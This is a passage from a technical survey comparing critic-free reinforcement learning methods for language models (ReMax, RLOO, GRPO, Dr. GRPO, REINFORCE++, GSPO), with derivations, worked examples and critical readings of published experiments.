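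ReMax matched PPO's quality without a critic. In the Llama-2 experiment, the two methods reached similar rewards on held-out prompts. Li and colleagues also had GPT-4 compare each model's answers with those of the supervised model on the 805 instructions in AlpacaEval, a public test set. GPT-4 preferred ReMax's answers 81.4% of the time and PPO's 78.3%. Each percentage has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the two methods were roughly level. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which learns from the preference pairs without a reward model or new samples, won 68.3% of its comparisons.

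Li and colleagues also applied ReMax to Mistral-7B, a stronger open model, and raised its AlpacaEval win rate against an older OpenAI model from 92.78% to 94.78%. They did not train a PPO version for comparison, and acknowledge that PPO might have done as well with more tuning and computation than their resources allowed. ReMax achieved this gain with 20,000 training prompts. With 40,000 from the same source, the win rate fell to 92.80%, which they attribute to over-optimizing the reward model.

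### RLOO: every response serves as a baseline for the others

In ReMax, the greedy response provides a baseline but is not itself used to update the policy. RLOO uses every response for both purposes. The policy samples $k$ responses to the same prompt, and the gradient estimate is

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\Big[R(x,y_i)-\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\neq i}R(x,y_j)\Big]\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$$

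Here $R$ includes the KL penalty, and the expression in brackets is the advantage of response $i$. Kool, van Hoof and Welling had proposed the estimator in 2019, in a workshop paper with the title *Buy 4 REINFORCE Samples, Get a Baseline for Free!*

Suppose the policy writes four responses with rewards 1, 0, 0 and 1. For the first response, the other three rewards are 0, 0 and 1, with a mean of 1/3, so its advantage is $1-\tfrac13=+\tfrac23$. For the second, the other rewards are 1, 0 and 1, with a mean of 2/3, so its advantage is $0-\tfrac23=-\tfrac23$. By symmetry, the four advantages are $+\tfrac23$, $-\tfrac23$, $-\tfrac23$ and $+\tfrac23$.

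Leaving a response's own reward out of its baseline keeps the estimate unbiased, but including it would do little harm. If $\bar R$ is the mean of all $k$ rewards, then

$$R_i-\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\neq i}R_j=\frac{k}{k-1}\,\big(R_i-\bar R\big)$$

With rewards 1, 0, 0 and 1, subtracting the full mean of 1/2 gives advantages of $\pm\tfrac12$, which are three quarters of RLOO's. The gradient has the same direction but is smaller, as if the learning rate were lower. GRPO subtracts the full mean and then divides by the standard deviation of the rewards.

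With two responses, the RLOO estimate simplifies to

$$\frac{R_1-R_2}{2}\,\big(\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_2\mid x)\big)$$

so training makes the better response more likely and the worse one less likely, in proportion to the gap between their rewards. If all the responses to a prompt have the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

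RLOO's baseline is noisy because it comes from only $k-1$ samples. If the reward on a prompt has variance $\sigma^2$, RLOO's advantages have variance $\sigma^2 k/(k-1)$. That is $2\sigma^2$ with two responses and $\tfrac43\sigma^2$ with four, compared with $\sigma^2$ for a baseline equal to the exact average reward. Averaging over the $k$ responses compensates for this. ReMax and two-sample RLOO both generate two responses per prompt, but only RLOO trains on both, which is why Ahmadian and colleagues preferred it. RLOO saves the memory a critic would use, but it takes more time to generate the extra responses.

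### The argument against PPO's components

Whereas a simulated robot learning to walk starts with random behaviour, the policy in RLHF starts as a language model that already writes sensible answers. Ahmadian and colleagues argue that this makes the gradient much less noisy. After the first token of a response, the supervised fine-tuned Llama-7B model they examined put about 60% of its probability on the most likely next token and more than 90% on the top 16, out of a vocabulary of 32,000. In effect, the policy chooses among far fewer actions than the vocabulary size suggests.

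This evidence is weaker than it appears. Even if the most likely token had a probability of 0.6 at every step, a 60-token response would consist entirely of most likely tokens about once in 20 trillion attempts. The policy can still produce an enormous number of different responses, and the noise in the gradient depends on how much their rewards differ. Ahmadian and colleagues inferred that the noise was low but did not measure the gradient's variance directly. Li and colleagues' REINFORCE runs were unstable even though their policies had also been through supervised fine-tuning. Starting from a good policy therefore does not remove the need for a baseline, although it may well reduce the need for anything more elaborate.

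"Back to Basics", the RLOO paper, tested the critic most directly by training Llama-7B with PPO on the HH data at GAE $\lambda$ values of 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1. The reward was highest at $\lambda=1$, where there is no bootstrapping, and fell steadily as $\lambda$ decreased. The paper concludes that bootstrapping introduces harmful bias to reduce noise that was not a problem.

But the result also depends on how accurate the critic was, since an exact critic would add no bias even at $\lambda=0$. The experiment shows that this critic was not accurate enough to bootstrap from, and a better one might have given a different result. Ahmadian and colleagues show the test for only one model and dataset, the pair on which their PPO fell furthest behind the other methods.

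"Back to Basics", the RLOO paper, found little use for clipping. On average, clipping affected less than 5% of the loss in a batch, and removing both it and the probability ratio at $\lambda=1$ slightly improved the reward. This is expected, because the experiments took only two gradient steps per batch, compared with InstructGPT's eight, and clipping cannot affect the first step. The finding supports removing clipping when each batch is used only once or twice, but it is weak evidence about training runs in which the policy moves further from the one that produced the samples. Later algorithms such as GSPO and CISPO revisit clipping for those runs.

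Their last argument is that RLHF can be treated as a contextual bandit. The reward model scores only complete responses, so they treat each response as one action. They tested this against methods that treat each token as an action.

### The Cohere experiments

Ahmadian and colleagues used two preference datasets, TL;DR and HH. TL;DR contains Reddit posts with summaries and people's judgements of which summaries are better. For HH, they used the same version as Li and colleagues. They trained Pythia-6.9B, an open research model, on both datasets, and Llama-7B on HH only. For each pairing of model and dataset, all the methods that use a reward model shared the same one.

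To evaluate the trained models, they took 1,000 test prompts and had GPT-4 choose between the model's response and a reference response from the dataset. For HH, the reference was the reply that people had preferred. These are the percentages of comparisons that each method won:

| Method | TL;DR (Pythia) | HH (Pythia) | HH (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four responses per prompt | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
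| RLOO, two responses per prompt | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| REINFORCE with running-average baseline | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| Vanilla policy gradient | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| DPO | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |

Vanilla policy gradient is PPO with $\lambda=1$ and no probability ratio or clipping. It still treats each token as an action and trains a critic, but uses the critic only as a baseline.

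Four-sample RLOO beats PPO by 10.3, 14.5 and 32.1 points. These totals combine several changes, and the other methods in the table make it possible to split them into three steps:

| Change | TL;DR (Pythia) | HH (Pythia) | HH (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|
| From PPO to vanilla policy gradient: remove bootstrapping, ratio and clipping | +2.8 | +7.2 | +20.3 |
| From vanilla policy gradient to REINFORCE: treat the response as one action and replace the critic with a running average | +0.3 | +1.5 | +3.0 |
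| From REINFORCE to four-sample RLOO: use a baseline for each prompt and more responses | +7.2 | +5.8 | +8.8 |

Treating the whole response, rather than each token, as a single action is the step that gives the bandit view its name, and it makes the smallest difference on every dataset. All three differences favour REINFORCE, but none is clearly distinguishable from zero, because with 1,000 prompts each win rate has a standard error of about 1.5 points. Ahmadian and colleagues read this as evidence that modelling partial responses is unnecessary.

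Even this comparison changes both the actions and the baseline. Without bootstrapping, the two methods have the same expected gradient, so any systematic difference has to come from noise. The comparison therefore mainly tests whether a critic makes a better baseline than a running average. Here it did not, even though the critic receives the prompt and the partial response as input and the running average ignores both. The critic may have learned too slowly or too inaccurately to make use of them. A cleaner test of the choice of action would keep the leave-one-out baseline and treat each token as an action, which Ahmadian and colleagues list among the things they did not try.

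RLOO's further gain of 6 to 9 points over REINFORCE has two possible causes, its prompt-specific baseline and its training on two or four responses per prompt instead of one. Averaged over the three settings, REINFORCE won 54.6% of comparisons, two-sample RLOO 61.3% and four-sample RLOO 61.9%. Going from two responses to four added only 0.6 points, which suggests that the better baseline mattered more than the amount of data. But even two-sample RLOO had twice as much data as REINFORCE. A PPO run with four responses per prompt would have shown how much of RLOO's lead over PPO came from the extra samples.

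The results on HH with Pythia also show how noisy these comparisons are. RLOO won 47.6% with two responses but only 43.7% with four, a 3.9-point reversal that is larger than any difference between REINFORCE and vanilla policy gradient.

### Was the PPO baseline weak?

The largest gap in the comparison, 20.3 points, is between PPO and vanilla policy gradient on HH with Llama, but there are good reasons to doubt that it reflects PPO at its best. After PPO training, the Llama model's responses averaged 16.5 tokens, about one sentence. They averaged 39.1 tokens with vanilla policy gradient, 47.2 with REINFORCE, 58.6 with two-sample RLOO, and 60.6 with four-sample RLOO.

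The win rates of these five methods follow the same order as the lengths. On HH, GPT-4 judged which response was more helpful, and a single sentence is often less helpful than a short paragraph. Length doesn't fully explain the win rates, since DPO's responses were much longer, at 104.4 tokens, but won slightly less often than RLOO's. Still, a policy that answers requests for help in one sentence probably went wrong during training, so beating it says little about how a method would compare with a PPO run that worked.

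Li and colleagues' results support this suspicion. They also trained PPO on HH, starting from the newer Llama-2-7B. Their PPO model beat its own supervised model in 78.3% of comparisons and came within about three points of ReMax. The two studies used different base models, test prompts and reference responses, so their percentages are not directly comparable. Still, PPO trailed a critic-free method by about three points in one study and 32 in the other. This discrepancy is more likely due to how well each group's PPO run worked than to the critic itself.

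Unequal tuning of the learning rate does not seem to be responsible. Ahmadian and colleagues tried three learning rates for RLOO and two for PPO, but both sets included $10^{-6}$, the rate they finally used for every method. PPO has other settings that can be badly tuned, including four that Li and colleagues say ReMax does not need: the clipping limit, the GAE coefficient $\lambda$, the critic's learning rate, and the number of passes over each batch. A method that works only after careful adjustment of all four is harder to use, even if it eventually performs just as well. This is a strong practical argument for REINFORCE-style methods, but it does not show that a critic has nothing to contribute.

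The TL;DR results are better evidence against PPO. PPO won 67.6% of comparisons there, slightly more than DPO, so nothing suggests that the PPO run failed. Four-sample RLOO still beat it by 10.3 points. By the breakdown above, 7.2 of those points came from the per-prompt baseline and the extra responses, and only 2.8 from removing bootstrapping, the ratio and clipping.

Ahmadian and colleagues had GPT-4 judge the responses instead of people, and they acknowledge that they did not check whether human evaluators would agree with it. They also did not study over-optimization, where the reward model's score keeps rising while the quality of the responses falls. This matters when comparing optimizers because the method that raises the score fastest may also over-optimize soonest.

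### Later work on preference data

NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) used RLOO to train Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which has ten times as many parameters as the models in the Cohere experiments. The researchers chose it over PPO and DPO because an earlier study, which had produced one of NVIDIA's reward models, found that RLOO performed substantially better with similar data. Training raised the model's score on Arena Hard, a set of difficult user requests, from 62.4 to 87.0.

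They did not repeat the comparison with PPO in this work, so the result shows that RLOO works well at this scale but not that it works better than PPO. They did repeat the RLOO training with different reward models, which changed the Arena Hard score by as much as 17 points. The score was 87.0 with a reward model for English, 80.7 with the older NVIDIA reward model, and 69.8 with a multilingual one.

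RLOO is also used beyond preference data. In *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026), models learn to operate simulated apps, and the reward is the fraction of automatic tests they pass. The training algorithm, LOOP, combines leave-one-out advantages with PPO's clipped objective so that it can take several gradient steps on each batch. Because computing power was limited, the researchers took only one step per batch, which makes LOOP identical to RLOO.

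*Beyond Importance Sampling* (2026) includes a newer comparison on preference data between PPO and GRPO, which is critic-free like RLOO. The experiment fine-tuned a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on the helpfulness part of HH, with three random seeds per method. GRPO reached a competitive reward, but its KL divergence from the reference model kept growing, to roughly 0.75 by the end of training. PPO reached a moderate reward, and its divergence levelled off at around 0.43.

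That paper mainly introduces a rival to both algorithms, so there was less reason to tune either of them carefully. GRPO also usually handles the KL penalty differently. Lambert explains that GRPO adds the penalty as a separate term in the loss, while RLOO subtracts it from the reward. The extra drift may therefore come from the penalty rather than the missing critic. The experiment still shows why a comparison should report divergence as well as reward. A policy that is free to move further from the reference model can reach a higher score without a better optimizer, and the win rates in *Back to Basics* do not measure how far each policy had moved.

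## GRPO: from DeepSeekMath to DeepSeek-R1

Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced GRPO, the critic-free method that spread furthest, in *DeepSeekMath*, which appeared in the same month as *Back to Basics*. They used it to train a 7-billion-parameter model on school and competition mathematics problems. Their employer, the Chinese company DeepSeek, later used GRPO to train DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers.

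### Why DeepSeek dropped the critic

GRPO replaces the prediction of PPO's critic with the average reward of several responses to the same question. One reason was the memory and computation that the critic takes up. Shao and colleagues also doubted that the critic could learn to be accurate at every token, because the reward model usually scores only the last one.

The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (*Nature*, 2025) extends the second reason. A model that reasons at length often revises what it has written. If it makes an error at token 500 and corrects it at token 900, the text up to token 500 predicts the final reward poorly. This argument concerns how hard a critic's predictions are to learn. An exact critic would still be well defined, since it would average over the continuations that correct the error and those that don't.

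### One GRPO update

Suppose the question is 17 × 24 and the policy samples a group of $G=8$ responses, of which one arrives at 408. An automatic checker gives that response a reward of 1 and the others 0. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by its standard deviation:

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\bar R}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

Here the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.331, so the correct response gets an advantage of +2.65 and each wrong one gets −0.38. Every token in a response receives that response's advantage. GRPO then applies PPO's clipping to each token, averages over the tokens in each response, and averages over the group:

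$$\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\Big[\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)A_i\big)-\beta\,k_{i,t}\Big]$$

Here $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens in response $i$, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability ratio of its token $t$. The last term is the KL penalty, which GRPO puts in the loss instead of the reward, with the estimate

$$k=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}-\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}-1$$

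for each token. This estimate is never negative, and its average is the KL divergence between policy and reference. Its gradient is a different matter. Differentiating $k$ gives $(1-\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\pi_\theta)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta$, whereas a penalty in the reward gives $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta$. For a token that the policy has made twenty times as likely as the reference model does, the factor is 0.95 in GRPO and 3.0 with the penalty in the reward. For a token that it has made twenty times less likely, the factors are −19 and −3.0. GRPO's penalty therefore pulls back only weakly on tokens that training has promoted, and occasionally pulls very hard on tokens it has suppressed.

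Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *REINFORCE++* that GRPO's penalty gradient is, on average, the gradient of the KL divergence in the opposite direction, from the reference to the policy. This may help explain GRPO's extra drift in *Beyond Importance Sampling*.

For DeepSeekMath, Shao and colleagues sampled 64 responses of up to 1,024 tokens for each of about 144,000 questions and scored them with a trained reward model. Accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH (competition problems). Shao and colleagues did not run PPO for comparison. On a 1.3-billion-parameter model, GRPO did better than a simpler method that trains equally on every correct response and ignores wrong ones.

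DeepSeekMath also tests GRPO with a second reward model that scores each step of a solution. A token's advantage is then the sum of the normalized scores from its own step onward, so tokens in the same response can have different advantages. This version outperformed the one with a single score per response. It also had more information, so the result is better evidence for richer rewards than for any particular way of dividing up one final score. The comparison still shows that credit assignment within a response can help in mathematics and can be done without a critic.

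### The same baseline as RLOO

GRPO includes the response being scored in the group mean, and this only rescales RLOO's advantages. The mean reward of the other responses is $(G\bar R-R_i)/(G-1)$. Subtracting it from $R_i$ leaves $\tfrac{G}{G-1}(R_i-\bar R)$, so the mean-centred reward is $(G-1)/G$ times the RLOO advantage. In the example, RLOO gives the correct response an advantage of 1 and each wrong one −1/7. Multiplying by 7/8 gives +0.875 and −0.125, which are GRPO's values before it divides by the standard deviation. *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls the centred version biased because of this factor, but with a fixed group size a slightly higher learning rate cancels it. With 64 responses, the difference is under 2%.

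The substantive differences between the two methods are the division by the standard deviation, the division by length, the clipped ratio and the placement of the KL penalty. Clipping had no effect in DeepSeekMath because the policy took only one step per batch, so every ratio was 1. GRPO's loss has a term for each token, as PPO's does, but with an outcome reward its advantages are those of a bandit method.

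### PPO against GRPO at DeepSeek

DeepSeek compared PPO and GRPO on MATH using DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, which has 16 billion parameters, 2.4 billion of them active per token. With GAE's $\lambda$ at 0.95, which DeepSeek's *Nature* supplement describes as the default in most open-source PPO code, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO. With $\lambda=1$, it came close to GRPO. The supplement shows these results only as training curves.

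*Back to Basics* had found the same pattern on preference data. DeepSeek's comparison indicates that bootstrapping from this critic hurt performance, while using it as a baseline worked about as well as using a group mean. The comparison covers one model and one task. Scale AI later compared PPO and GRPO under more closely matched conditions.

DeepSeek concluded that PPO can perform comparably to GRPO but requires tuning $\lambda$ and training a second large model. According to the supplement, PPO's per-token KL penalties also add up over a response, which may discourage the long answers that DeepSeek wanted. This problem is unrelated to the critic, since a PPO implementation could put the penalty in the loss, as GRPO does. The policy may also need to move far from where it started over thousands of training steps, so DeepSeek periodically replaced the reference model with the latest policy.

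### Dividing by the standard deviation

With 0/1 rewards and a fraction $p$ of correct responses in the group, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. It is largest when half the responses are correct, so dividing by it boosts prompts that are very hard or very easy for the current policy. For groups of eight:

| Correct responses | Mean subtracted only: correct / wrong | Also divided by std: correct / wrong | Sum of absolute advantages: before / after division |
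|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.875 / −0.125 | +2.65 / −0.38 | 1.75 / 5.3 |
| 4 | +0.5 / −0.5 | +1 / −1 | 4 / 8 |
| 7 | +0.125 / −0.875 | +0.38 / −2.65 | 1.75 / 5.3 |
| 8 | 0 / – | 0 / – | 0 / 0 |

The division multiplies the advantages by 3.0 when one response is correct and by 2 when four are. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls this a difficulty bias. As the last column shows, medium-difficulty prompts still have the largest total, but the total for a prompt with one correct response rises from 44% to 66% of the total for a prompt with four.

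When the group is large, GRPO follows the gradient of the success rate $p$ divided by $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is the gradient of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) cites Davis and Recht's 2025 proof that GRPO maximizes an arcsine transformation of the success rate. On this scale, going from 1% to 2% on a hard prompt counts about four times as much as going from 50% to 51% on a medium one. This weighting is a bias if the aim is the highest average score, but someone who cares most about hard problems might choose it on purpose.

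As with RLOO, a group whose responses all earn the same reward provides no learning signal. Such groups are common. If the policy solves a problem 90% of the time, all eight responses are correct in 43% of groups, and if it solves a problem 1% of the time, all eight are wrong in 92% of groups. DAPO, a popular variant of GRPO, therefore discards groups with identical rewards. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), which uses DAPO to train models on mathematics, keeps only groups with at least one correct and one incorrect response.

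Filtering avoids empty updates, but it does not help the policy learn from problems it never solves. Shao and colleagues found that after GRPO training, DeepSeekMath's majority vote over several attempts was right more often, but the chance that at least one attempt was right did not rise. They took this to mean that training had made correct answers more frequent among those the model could already produce.

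### Dividing by length, and Dr. GRPO

The $1/|y_i|$ averaging in GRPO changes which responses training favours, because each token's weight in the policy gradient becomes $(R_i-b)/|y_i|$ instead of $R_i-b$. If two wrong responses both have an advantage of −0.38, but one is 200 tokens long and the other 2,000, each token in the longer response gets a tenth of the penalty. Among correct responses, the tokens in shorter ones are reinforced more strongly. In effect, GRPO favours short correct answers most, followed by long correct answers, long wrong answers and short wrong answers.

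Dividing by length also invalidates the proof that a baseline is unbiased. That proof requires the baseline to be the same for every response, but $b/|y|$ is larger for short ones. Spreading one advantage evenly over all tokens does not cause the length bias by itself, although *RL in Name Only?* (2025) attributes the bias to it. RLOO also gives every token the same advantage, but it doesn't divide by length and has no such bias.

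Liu and colleagues proposed Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), which drops the division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards and replaces the division by each response's length with division by a constant, such as the maximum response length. It keeps the group mean and PPO's clipping. When all its ratios equal 1 and there is no KL penalty, Dr. GRPO is the same as RLOO up to a constant factor.

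They compared GRPO and Dr. GRPO by training Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on MATH questions with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Rewards and response lengths rose together in both runs, but under GRPO the responses kept getting longer after the reward had nearly stopped improving. Dr. GRPO limited this growth and produced much shorter wrong answers on five mathematics benchmarks with similar accuracy, so its benefit was efficiency. Because the experiment removed both divisions together, it does not show the separate effect of no longer dividing by the standard deviation.

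*Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025), which trains models on only correct or only incorrect responses, also found that its main performance trends stayed the same with the corrected, unbiased loss.

Liu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, with Dr. GRPO in 27 hours on eight GPUs. It correctly answered 13 of the 30 questions (43.3%) on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. Its average over five benchmarks was 51.4%, up from 26.5% for the original model with the same prompt template. But the original model scored 38.2% with no template, so removing the template would have produced nearly half of the gain without any training. There was no GRPO run at this size to compare with.

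Liu and colleagues also suggest that length bias contributed to the steady growth in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses during training. Many people took this growth as a sign that the model, R1's experimental predecessor, was learning to reflect. Two facts count against a large role for the bias. First, in Liu and colleagues' own measurements, R1-Zero's correct answers to MATH questions averaged about 4,965 characters, compared with 621 for the model it started from, and its incorrect answers averaged 8,206, compared with 1,039. Both grew about eightfold, whereas the bias should have held back the correct ones. Second, the GRPO formula in the *Nature* supplement doesn't divide by length. It also uses one ratio for the whole response, an idea that GSPO later developed. If DeepSeek's code followed that formula, R1-Zero had no length bias of this kind, but the formula may be simplified.

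Liu and colleagues found the same bias in all five open-source PPO implementations they examined, which divide the loss by response length although PPO's objective does not. They suspect that programmers carried the habit over from pretraining, where every text has the same fixed length and the division only rescales the loss. In a comparison of PPO and GRPO that used such code, both methods would have the length bias.

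### REINFORCE++: normalizing over the batch

Hu and colleagues still divide by a standard deviation but compute it over the whole batch, typically 1,024 responses or more. The basic version of their method can work with a single response per prompt. It subtracts the KL penalty from the reward, then subtracts the batch mean and divides by the batch standard deviation. The other version, REINFORCE++ with baseline, first subtracts the mean of each prompt's group and then divides by the batch standard deviation. Every prompt in the batch shares that divisor, so it acts like an adjustment to the learning rate and does not favour hard or easy prompts. Apart from clipping and the KL penalty, this second version is RLOO with a step size that adjusts automatically.

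Their case against GRPO rests partly on a proof that assumes the rewards for a prompt follow a normal distribution. A response with an unusually high reward also raises the group's standard deviation, so GRPO divides its advantage by a larger number. The advantage is therefore not proportional to how much better the response is. This distortion fades as the group grows, because one response then has little influence on the standard deviation, but the reweighting of prompts by difficulty remains at any group size.

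Hu and colleagues also warn that advantages "explode" as the standard deviation of a group's rewards approaches zero. This is overstated, because the numerator shrinks too. In a group of $G$ responses, no standardized advantage can exceed $\sqrt{G-1}$, or 2.65 for a group of eight. The actual problem is that trivial differences in reward produce full-sized updates. If a reward model scores the two responses in a group 1.30 and 1.31, GRPO assigns them advantages of −1 and +1, the same as if the scores were 0 and 3.

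Their experiments with checkable rewards mostly favour the batch version:

| Training task | Test | GRPO | REINFORCE++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 questions from AIME 2024 | AIME 2025, one attempt | 0.0 | 2.5 |
| 30 questions from AIME 2024 | AIME 2025, best of 16 attempts | 0.4 | 40.0 |
| Logic puzzles | Average over puzzle sizes | 55.7 | 62.1 |
| MATH questions | AIME 2024 | 18.96 | 21.04 |
| MATH questions | MATH-500 | 73.00 | 72.00 |
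| Mathematics with Python tools | Average of five competitions | 22.58 | 24.10 (with baseline) |

In the first comparison, GRPO reached 95% on the 30 questions it trained on but failed on new ones, while REINFORCE++ reached 71% on the training questions. The contrast is dramatic but artificial, because few developers would train on only 30 questions. With ordinary amounts of data, the differences on mathematics are one to two points in either direction, and Hu and colleagues give no error bars.

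The tool-use experiment also included PPO, which scored 21.85, slightly below GRPO. Hu and colleagues don't report PPO's $\lambda$, and DeepSeek's comparison suggests that this setting could matter more than the gap between the methods. About 70% of REINFORCE++'s lead over GRPO comes from one competition, AIME 2025, and the two methods also used different KL estimates. Hu and colleagues cite more direct support from ScaleRL, a large study of training methods that found batch normalization "slightly superior" to group normalization.

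### How good is a group mean?

The sampled mean is a noisy estimate of the policy's true average reward on a prompt. Zhou and colleagues calculated how much error this noise adds to the gradient, first for a simplified GRPO without standard deviations, clipping or a KL penalty. They rewrote its gradient as the average of the two-response RLOO estimates from all pairs of responses in the group. Statisticians call this type of average a U-statistic and have studied its errors since the 1940s. For one prompt, the mean squared error of the gradient has a main part that shrinks as $1/G$ and a remainder that shrinks as $1/G^2$. The main part equals the error of an "oracle" method that knows the true average reward. With 64 responses, as in DeepSeekMath, Zhou and colleagues consider the remainder negligible.

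Larger groups are not always better, since a fixed budget of $N$ responses then covers fewer prompts. The error over the whole batch is roughly

$$\frac1N\Big(aG+b+\frac{c}{G}\Big)$$

where $a$ reflects how much the gradient differs between prompts, $b$ is the oracle's noise and $c$ is the extra noise from estimating the baseline. The minimum is at $G=\sqrt{c/a}$, which does not depend on $N$. A developer with a larger budget should therefore add prompts and leave the group size alone. *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* measures the gradient's error at different group sizes with the budget fixed, on four datasets and at four points in training, to show how much the choice matters.

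Zhou and colleagues also prove that for large groups this gradient has the smallest possible error among methods whose baseline depends only on the prompt. They assume that a response's reward is uncorrelated with the squared size of its gradient. This assumption fails in the earlier ReMax example, where the response with probability 0.1 had both the lower reward and a much larger gradient, and using the average reward as a baseline was worse than using no baseline.

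More importantly for the bandit view, the theorem covers only baselines that depend on the prompt alone, which excludes PPO's critic, whose baseline changes from token to token. The theorem shows that a large group does nearly as well as an exact critic given only the prompt, but an accurate critic that is also given the partial response could still do better.

### Checkable answers and human preferences

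GRPO's reputation comes mainly from tasks where a program can check the answer. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero directly from a base model, rewarding only correct answers and the required format. For R1, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek first fine-tuned on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, then applied reinforcement learning, then fine-tuned again on a mix of reasoning and other tasks, and finally ran a second round of reinforcement learning to make the model more helpful and harmless. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover R1, explains that the first round used only rule-based rewards and the second added reward models trained on preferences.

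R1's results in mathematics and programming are therefore weak evidence of GRPO's merits for RLHF. DeepSeek did use GRPO with preference rewards, but only on a model that had already learned to reason, and its published comparison with PPO was on MATH. DeepSeekMath is an intermediate case because its reward came from a neural network, as in RLHF, but that network was trained to judge mathematical correctness.

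The kind of reward also affects how much GRPO's KL penalty matters. A program that checks answers stays accurate however far the policy moves, so Liu and colleagues drop the penalty. A reward model can become less accurate as the policy moves, so the penalty and the weaknesses of GRPO's version of it matter more.

Subtracting the group mean makes particular sense for rewards learned from preferences, because it removes the reward model's arbitrary zero point, which can differ from prompt to prompt. Dividing by the standard deviation is harder to justify. The gap between two scores reflects how likely people are to prefer the better response, and the division erases that information. With 0/1 rewards, the division only changes each prompt's weight, but with a reward model it can also amplify the model's errors on prompts where all the responses are about equally good.

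Hu and colleagues ran one of the few comparisons of these methods on human preferences. They trained Llama-3-8B with each method on 20,000 prompts, using a reward model trained on about 700,000 preference pairs, and tested the results on Arena-Hard. GRPO scored 46.8, single-response REINFORCE++ 46.7, ReMax 45.1 and RLOO 44.6. GRPO's reward rose fastest, but so did its KL divergence, and Hu and colleagues suspect that the policy was exploiting flaws in the reward model.

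In the Cohere experiments, by contrast, RLOO beat REINFORCE with a running-average baseline by 6 to 9 points. In Hu and colleagues' test, which did not include PPO, a baseline shared by the whole batch did at least as well as one for each prompt, even though a shared baseline doesn't remove the reward model's arbitrary zero point for each prompt. This may be because sampling one response per prompt lets each batch cover four times as many prompts as sampling four.

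## GSPO and CISPO: what remains of PPO's probability ratio

GRPO dropped PPO's critic but kept its probability ratio and clipping, and researchers disagree about what to call the result. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) defines PPO by its clipped ratio and therefore counts GRPO as a variant. Lambert describes CISPO, a later critic-free method, as a return to a REINFORCE-style formulation. The choice of name matters only if the ratio affects training. It has no effect with one gradient step on fresh samples, and even with two steps, clipping affected less than 5% of the loss in the Cohere experiments. In many large training runs since then, the policy has moved much further from the one that generated the samples.

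### How samples go out of date

Training is *off-policy* when the responses come from a different policy than the one being updated. This usually happens because developers split a batch of responses into minibatches and update the policy on each in turn, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) explains that large models and long responses require large batches to keep the hardware busy. *DAPO* (2025) sampled 8,192 responses at a time and took 16 steps on them, so by the last step the policy had changed 15 times since it generated them.

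Waiting for slow responses also wastes hardware, because if one response runs to 60,000 tokens, the processors that finished early sit idle. *Every Step Evolves* (2025) describes how Inclusion AI avoided this when it trained Ring-1T, a reasoning model with a trillion parameters. Once the finished responses reach a set number of tokens, the trainer updates the policy on them, and the updated policy continues the unfinished ones. This made each training step about 1.5 times as fast, with similar rewards, but the beginning and end of a response can come from different policies.

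Two copies of the same policy can assign different probabilities to the same token, because developers usually generate responses with one program and compute gradients with another, and the programs have small numerical differences. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), the Chinese company MiniMax's report on a 456-billion-parameter reasoning model, describes a case in which the correlation between the two programs' token probabilities was only a little over 0.9 and the reward would not rise. MiniMax traced most of the error to the output layer and computed that layer at higher precision, which raised the correlation above 0.99 and allowed training to proceed.

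Mixture-of-experts models make the problem worse. In these models, a router sends each token through a few of many subnetworks, called experts, and a tiny change in the weights can change which experts the router selects. Zheng and colleagues found that after a single gradient step, a 48-layer Qwen model used about 10% different experts for the same response.

### The correction for a whole response

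In a contextual bandit, importance sampling has to reweight the whole response, so the correct ratio is a product over its tokens:

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\theta_{\mathrm{old}}}(y\mid x)}=\prod_{t=1}^{|y|}\rho_t$$

This correction is unbiased but very noisy for long responses. If every token in a 1,000-token response has a ratio of 1.01, the response gets a weight of about 21,000. If every ratio is 0.99, the weight is about 0.00004. A single response can therefore outweigh the rest of the batch. The noise was a much smaller problem when responses were a paragraph long. For a 60-token response, about the length that RLOO produced with Llama in the Cohere experiments, a ratio of 1.01 per token gives a weight of only 1.8.

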